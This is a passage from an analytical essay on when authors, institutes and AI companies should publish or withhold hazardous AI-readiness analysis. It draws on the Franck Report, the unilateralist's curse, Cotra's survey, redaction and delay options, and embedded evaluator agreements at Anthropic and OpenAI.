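Governments faced a similar choice over the atomic bomb. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), who were scientists on the Manhattan Project, analysed the bomb's political consequences and argued against using it on a city without first demonstrating it. They predicted that other countries could have such weapons within ten years (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). The project classified the report as secret. A government committee considered the scientists' case on June 21 and still saw no alternative to using the bomb (Wikipedia, *Franck Report*). The public could read the report only in 1946, after officials had censored parts of it. Wellerstein (2012) traced the cuts in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Some removed references to thorium, a possible source of bomb material that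 the United States was secretly trying to buy up. Others were plainly political, including the removal of a sentence that apparently warned that other nations might regard America as "a nascent Germany". Secrecy kept the report from revealing the bomb before August 1945, but it also kept Congress and the public from debating the scientists' advice while it could still affect the decision. A debate might have changed nothing, since the officials who did consider the advice rejected it. Secrecy also did not prevent the arms race that the scientists had foreseen, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

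### Signs that a hazard claim is sincere

The most useful sign that someone is withholding a document because it is dangerous, rather than embarrassing, is a specific account of who would do what harm with the information. American courts expect something similar from government agencies. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, restated that an agency can win a Freedom of Information Act case on its own sworn statements if they give "reasonably specific detail" and no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith undermines them. In a September 2025 ruling summarised by the Justice Department (2025), a judge rejected a generic claim that some documents would reveal intelligence sources and methods.

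Explaining what harm disclosure would cause can reveal some of the withheld information. In FOIA lawsuits, agencies partly avoid this problem by providing an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. The public knows from one such index that the White House framework is seven pages long.

A restriction sincerely meant to prevent harm should also be narrow. If the danger lies in 139 attack methods, removing them is enough, whereas a government or company that fears embarrassment has to remove the conclusions. The restriction should end when the danger does, for example once companies have fixed the flaws. A few pieces of information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, may always be dangerous, but whoever withholds them can still promise to review the decision on a fixed date.

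Independent review of the material also makes it much riskier to bluff about a hazard. Judges in FOIA cases, for example, can inspect withheld records privately. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all hazard claims are sincere, and that 80% of sincere withholders but only 20% of insincere ones would allow such a check. A claim would then have an 80% chance of being sincere if the withholder allowed the check, and a 20% chance if they refused. Their response is informative only if insincere withholders are much more likely to refuse.

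Finally, a claim that publication is hazardous is easier to believe when the organization making it gains nothing from withholding the analysis. A company that does gain may still be right about the danger, but outsiders can reasonably ask it for stronger evidence on the other points.

| Case | Is the harm named? | Is the restriction narrow and temporary? | Has someone independent seen the material? | Does the withholder gain from silence? |
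|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST study | No | No, it covers the whole report | Partly, since the outside organisers know the results | Probably, by avoiding a political dispute |
| White House framework | Only in general terms | No, it covers all 60 pages and has no known end date | Nobody is known to have | Yes, by avoiding scrutiny |
| OpenAI's economic research | No, OpenAI has not claimed a hazard | Unknown | Nobody is known to have | Yes, if the findings were unfavourable |
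| Cuts to the Franck Report | No, though the thorium cuts suggest one | Narrow, but with no known end date | Its authors knew what officials had cut | Yes, for the political cuts |

None of these cases looks much like a sincere hazard claim, and in two of them nobody has publicly made one. The White House has the weakest case because it claimed grave harm and then withheld everything. Its case would be much stronger if a judge read the framework and agreed. Anthropic had a stronger case than any of these for redacting METR's assessment, because METR had seen the evidence and Anthropic had said what it feared, though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy.

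These signs are evidence only about motive. Someone who withholds analysis sincerely can overestimate the danger, and an official with selfish reasons for secrecy may still hold a document that would do harm if published. Independent researchers who withhold a readiness framework for fear of accelerating AI usually lose readers and professional credit, so their sincerity is easy to accept. Their estimate of the danger still needs checking, and their motives would need closer scrutiny if the framework criticised the ministry or AI company that paid for it.

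## Who should decide, and what lies between publishing and withholding?

A well-meaning author can misjudge the effects of a readiness framework, and so can everyone else who could publish something similar. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic decides for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the introduction of wild European rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

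### How the curse works

In the model, *N* people each decide whether to take a step that is in fact harmful. They all want what is best for everyone, but each person's estimate of the step's value contains a random error. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the step to be good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose ten institutes have each drafted the same harmful forecast, and each has an independent 10% chance of thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. None of the institutes is selfish, and they err towards caution as often as towards optimism, so the average of their estimates would probably be about right. But the most optimistic estimate determines whether the forecast is published. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's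 Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues assumed that people's errors are independent. That is unlikely in AI policy, where researchers read the same papers and ask the same colleagues for advice. A simple extension is to suppose that all ten institutes share a single judgment a fraction *c* of the time, and judge independently otherwise. The chance that somebody publishes is then

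*cp* + (1 − *c*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ].

The last column below shows what would happen if the institutes held a vote instead and needed six votes out of ten to publish.

| How often all ten judge alike (*c*) | Chance of publication if each can act alone | Chance of publication after a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 65% | 0.015% |
| Half the time | 38% | 5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

Shared judgment among the institutes weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes voting less useful. If ten institutes always agree, polling all of them adds nothing to asking one, and none of them will catch another's mistake.

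Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They can start by sharing evidence and reasoning, though this may be impossible when the dispute is over whether to share the information. Each person can also correct for the bias privately by acting only when the benefit looks large. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, someone who is the only person able to act should do so on any estimate above 0. Each person's threshold rises to 0.54 when two people can act, and to 1 when four can.

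Alternatively, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. The group could follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, each person can act on the result they would expect from one. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias towards action, although it would leave the group exposed to that person's mistakes.

The formula also applies to people who can block a good step. If ten reviewers can each veto a useful framework, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will veto it. Bostrom and colleagues called this spoiling and compared it to the veto in the UN Security Council. An institute that responds to the curse by requiring everyone's approval will withhold too much.

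### When the curse is no reason for silence

People can easily apply the unilateralist's curse too widely. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to mention it when they want to stop others from acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues against the belief that it affects all agents, because rational agents can take it into account.

Whether an author should publish a readiness framework depends heavily on why nobody else has published one. Suppose the author starts with even odds that publication would do good, and that each person's independent judgment is right 90% of the time. The author's own favourable judgment raises the probability to 90%. If a colleague considered publishing the same framework and decided it was too dangerous, the probability falls back to 50%, and a second such colleague lowers it to 10%. But if the colleagues never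 had the time or money to write a framework, their silence is no evidence of danger, and the probability stays at 90%. Lack of time or money probably explains most gaps in the literature on societal readiness.

The unilateralist's curse is a poor reason for silence when the people who could publish have a stake in keeping quiet. Bostrom and colleagues considered Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among them. They suggested that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak. They also accepted that conformity does harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone. A company economist who needs an employer's approval to publish on job losses may well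 be in that position.

### Cotra's survey of AI risk researchers

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra tried something close to a majority vote. Cotra wanted Open Philanthropy to invite grant applications for work measuring what systems built from language models could do in the real world. Cotra expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought a better shared understanding of AI would be worth it. To check whether going ahead would be an instance of the unilateralist's curse, Cotra surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI.

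Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive overall, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. At first, 16 had liked the idea and 11 had felt torn. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the grants, 53% of the 47 would have been in favour and 38% opposed.

Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the four with no idea. Soares thought evaluations might give people a false sense of security or fail to measure the real problems, and saw no workable plan for what to do once tests showed dangerous capabilities. Soares would have preferred more effort on hard limits to AI capabilities. A readiness framework partly answers the complaint about plans, but Soares was thinking of plans for controlling AI itself, and better-protected hospitals would do little to address that concern.

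Some of the support was conditional. One respondent who leaned positive would have objected to a $5 million project to train a leading model on many games, but thought smaller projects costing less than about $1 million were probably good. A single question about the whole programme could not show this distinction, and neither could a single vote on a framework with some harmless chapters and one risky one.

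One reader objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the 47 people, and opened the request with "I want to launch". The survey wasn't anonymous, so anyone hoping for a future grant had a reason to be polite. Cotra did take some precautions. The 47 included academics, policy researchers and people from AI companies and MIRI, and respondents could suggest people or schools of thought that Cotra had missed. The research team that became METR could not apply for the grants, because Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who ran its parent organisation.

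The objection is still a good one because, although politeness alone probably does not explain a result of 25 to one, nobody can tell how much it contributed. The respondents also belonged to one small field, so their errors may be correlated even though 25 of them rated their views as largely independent. An institute repeating the exercise could easily improve it by having an outsider collect anonymous answers and including some people from the ministries and professions that would use the work.

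### Options short of full publication

Cotra's respondents were judging whether a programme should go ahead, but an author with a finished document has more choices. In *Needed*, Kosoy (2020) called for AI alignment researchers to agree on which results to publish, whom to ask for advice, and what to do with results too dangerous to release. Organisations might have had internal rules, but as far as Kosoy knew, they did not share or coordinate them.

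In 2022 the company Conjecture published an information-hazard policy meant to avoid helping others make AI more capable. It sorts information into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for a defined group; and public, for anyone. The policy suits a company's technical ideas better than a readiness framework, because most of the people who need the framework are outside the company. An author can still apply the three levels to separate parts of a document.

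**Delay** works best when someone can use the time to remove the danger. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, as computer-security researchers do with software flaws. An institute could likewise tell a health ministry about a dangerous gap and publish six months later. The institute should set the date in advance and keep to it, or the ministry could put off publication, and the embarrassment, by never closing the gap. Waiting six months also uses up a quarter of the preparation time if the dangerous capability is two years away. Delay does little to stop a forecast from encouraging investors, who may find it just as exciting half a year later.

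**Redaction** is useful when the danger lies in a few details. Readers then have to trust the author about what is missing, unless an independent reviewer has seen both versions. METR (2025) reviewed both versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 against four criteria, including their scope.

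An author should also check whether the details are still secret. In 1979 the US Department of Energy tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. According to a commenter on Kosoy's post, the government's case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had printed some of the supposed secrets a few years earlier.

**Restricted readership** lets an author give the complete document to people who can act on it. But any one of them can leak it, which creates another unilateralist's curse. If 50 officials receive a framework and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With five officials, the chance falls to about 5%, but five may be too few to carry out the framework's recommendations.

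Publishing quietly is another possibility. Commenters on Kosoy's post suggested putting a paper online without advertising it, or using a pseudonym. One pointed out that software that compares writing styles might later expose the author, which could attract more attention than ordinary publication. A ministry would also have little reason to trust an anonymous framework. An institute could instead publish under its own name, skip the press release, and write directly to the officials who need the document. Anyone could then check it, but fewer people looking for an investment tip would find it.

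An author might also **publish the conclusions without the detailed list of gaps**. For example, the author could report publicly that a country lacks seven of the 12 protections its hospitals need, but give the list only to the ministry. Legislators would then have a reason to ask questions, but they couldn't tell whether the ministry was fixing the worst gaps first, so this approach makes sense only for gaps that an attacker could exploit. Hiding a list compiled from public sources, like Gandhi and colleagues' list for Australia, would achieve almost nothing.

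### Who should review a possible hazard?

All these options require someone to judge which parts are dangerous. Biologists have some experience of this. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help with biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to get outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues give both as examples of how a profession can reduce the unilateralist's curse without a law.

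A similar review process for AI policy could be small. Commenters on Kosoy's post proposed a list of trusted people who would give confidential advice, and recommended consulting senior colleagues when unsure whether to publish. One commenter noted that this only moves the problem from individuals to organisations, because the organisation with the loosest standards then decides for everyone. Including reviewers from several organisations would help with this.

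Three reviewers who decide by majority would do much better than one. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If one approval were enough to publish, the panel would let a harmful document through 27% of the time, and if one veto were enough to block publication, it would reject a useful document just as often. The author must also accept the first panel's decision. Otherwise they could keep trying panels until one approved, which would bring back the unilateralist's curse.

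Kosoy and one of the commenters disagreed about who should have a say. The commenter argued that the wider AI research community should help write any rules, because rules imposed by outsiders would make it defensive. Kosoy replied that the rules were for alignment researchers' own work, and that the wider AI community was the group they wanted to keep some results from. Kosoy's position makes sense for a new algorithm, but less sense for a readiness framework, which is written for institutions outside the field. A panel of AI safety researchers could judge whether developers would learn anything from the framework, but would probably know little about how useful it would be to a hospital or a finance ministry. A better panel would include someone who knows AI development, someone who knows how investors think, and someone from the kind of institution that would use the framework.

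### Publication terms inside AI companies

Authors who rely on a company's confidential information must also negotiate with it. In late 2026 leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, and the agreements show what authors can obtain. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish their conclusions with supporting evidence.

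Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators had access comparable to an employee's and could publish without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. What counts as narrow is debatable, given how much Anthropic cut from METR's acceleration assessment. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in November, though, it had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

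OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, on terms that differ between organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with tighter limits.

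| Evaluator | What the company can redact | What the evaluator cannot publish | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information, within narrow limits | No company veto over its reports | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions | Information from conversations with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm information affect its conclusions |
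| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. This clause is also the most useful one for readers, because a government can ask for the hidden evidence behind a conclusion only if it knows the evidence exists.

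Transluce's restriction on internal models is the most worrying for preparedness. Results about those models are the earliest warning of what the public will face, so withholding all of them comes close to a veto on the most timely findings. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the full findings and can hear disputes about redactions and access. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce mentions no government or legislature that will receive the full findings.

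Altman had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot with Transluce as much more restrictive, and Transluce also says it has less access than an employee. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each evaluator therefore has to negotiate its own terms, usually with a company that could choose another evaluator.

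Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views and tell careful evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra adds that rival companies find it legally and socially hard to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public reports. Cotra wants them to use these reports to copy each other's safety methods, but this also supports Anthropic's fear that rivals would copy whatever was speeding up its research. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about research methods.

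### A worked example

An author who decides whether to publish a framework as a whole may release a risky part because the rest is useful. Kosoy made a related point about technical research. A commenter had suggested publishing any result whose ratio of alignment benefit to capabilities benefit was above the average for all future research. Kosoy replied that someone whose other results were far above that average should still withhold one that was barely above it. By the same reasoning, an author should judge a forecast in a readiness framework on its own merits, however good the rest of the document is.

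In this invented example, an institute has written a framework for a country whose hospitals might face AI agents that can break into computer networks on their own.

| Part | Who gains | Who could misuse it | How to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indicators:** 40% of hospitals install urgent security updates within two weeks | The health ministry, hospital boards and insurers | Attackers, if the figures identify individual hospitals | Publish the national figure; send each hospital its own result |
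| **Thresholds:** an AI agent takes over a simulated hospital network within a day in at least five of ten attempts | Officials, who learn when to act, and evaluators, who learn what to test | A developer looking for a target | Publish the threshold and the protections it should trigger; give the simulated network only to evaluators |
| **Gaps:** nine missing rules or budgets, and three weaknesses in shared computer systems | Legislators, hospitals and the ministry | Attackers, who could exploit the three weaknesses | Publish the nine now; report the three privately and publish a description after six months |
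| **Cost estimates:** $300 million over three years | The finance ministry and parliament | Suppliers, who could raise their bids to match the estimates | Publish the total and the method; withhold individual prices until the government has signed contracts |
| **Timeline:** AI will probably cross the threshold in 12 to 36 months | Everyone who has to schedule the work | Investors and rival governments | Publish the range if it rests on public evidence; otherwise publish a less precise version after outside review |

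The indicators and costs are easy to deal with, because their hazards are local and have little to do with accelerating AI. The threshold looks more like a goal that developers could work toward, but a developer that wants to build hacking agents will already have its own tests, and the ministry may have no other way to decide when to start an emergency plan. A developer could, however, train an agent on the simulated network. Legislators don't need the network, so little would be lost by sharing it only with evaluators.

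The three weaknesses are the only gaps that call for secrecy. Suppose one is that 30 hospitals keep their backups on the same system, so a single attack could destroy every copy. The institute should tell the hospitals and their supplier at once. If they have not fixed the problem after six months, the institute can report publicly, without naming the system, that the hospitals' backups remain unsafe. Patients and legislators would then know about the failure, but an attacker would still have to find the weakness.

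The timeline is the hardest part, because investors can use it as easily as ministers can. Suppose the protections take 30 months to put in place. The ministry should start now whether AI is most likely to cross the threshold in 18, 24 or 28 months, so it would be enough to say that AI will probably cross it before the protections are ready. This statement gives investors less to work with than a date does, but it is also harder for outsiders to check and may be easier for a sceptical finance minister to ignore.

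If the institute used only public evidence, other forecasters could produce a similar range, so being vague would achieve very little. The institute should publish the range alongside the 30 months the protections need and explain how uncertain the forecast is. However, if a developer's confidential data brought the forecast forward by a year, even specialist investors would learn something new from it. The institute would then have good reason to publish the less precise version and show the full forecast to the ministry and independent reviewers.

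The institute can make routine decisions itself. A panel of three should review the timeline and the simulated network, decide by majority, and publish a short account of anything it withholds. The developer could redact its own confidential data, provided the institute could say how the redactions affected the forecast. The ministry should be able to correct factual errors and use the six months to fix the three weaknesses. It should not have a veto, because several of the gaps are its own fault.
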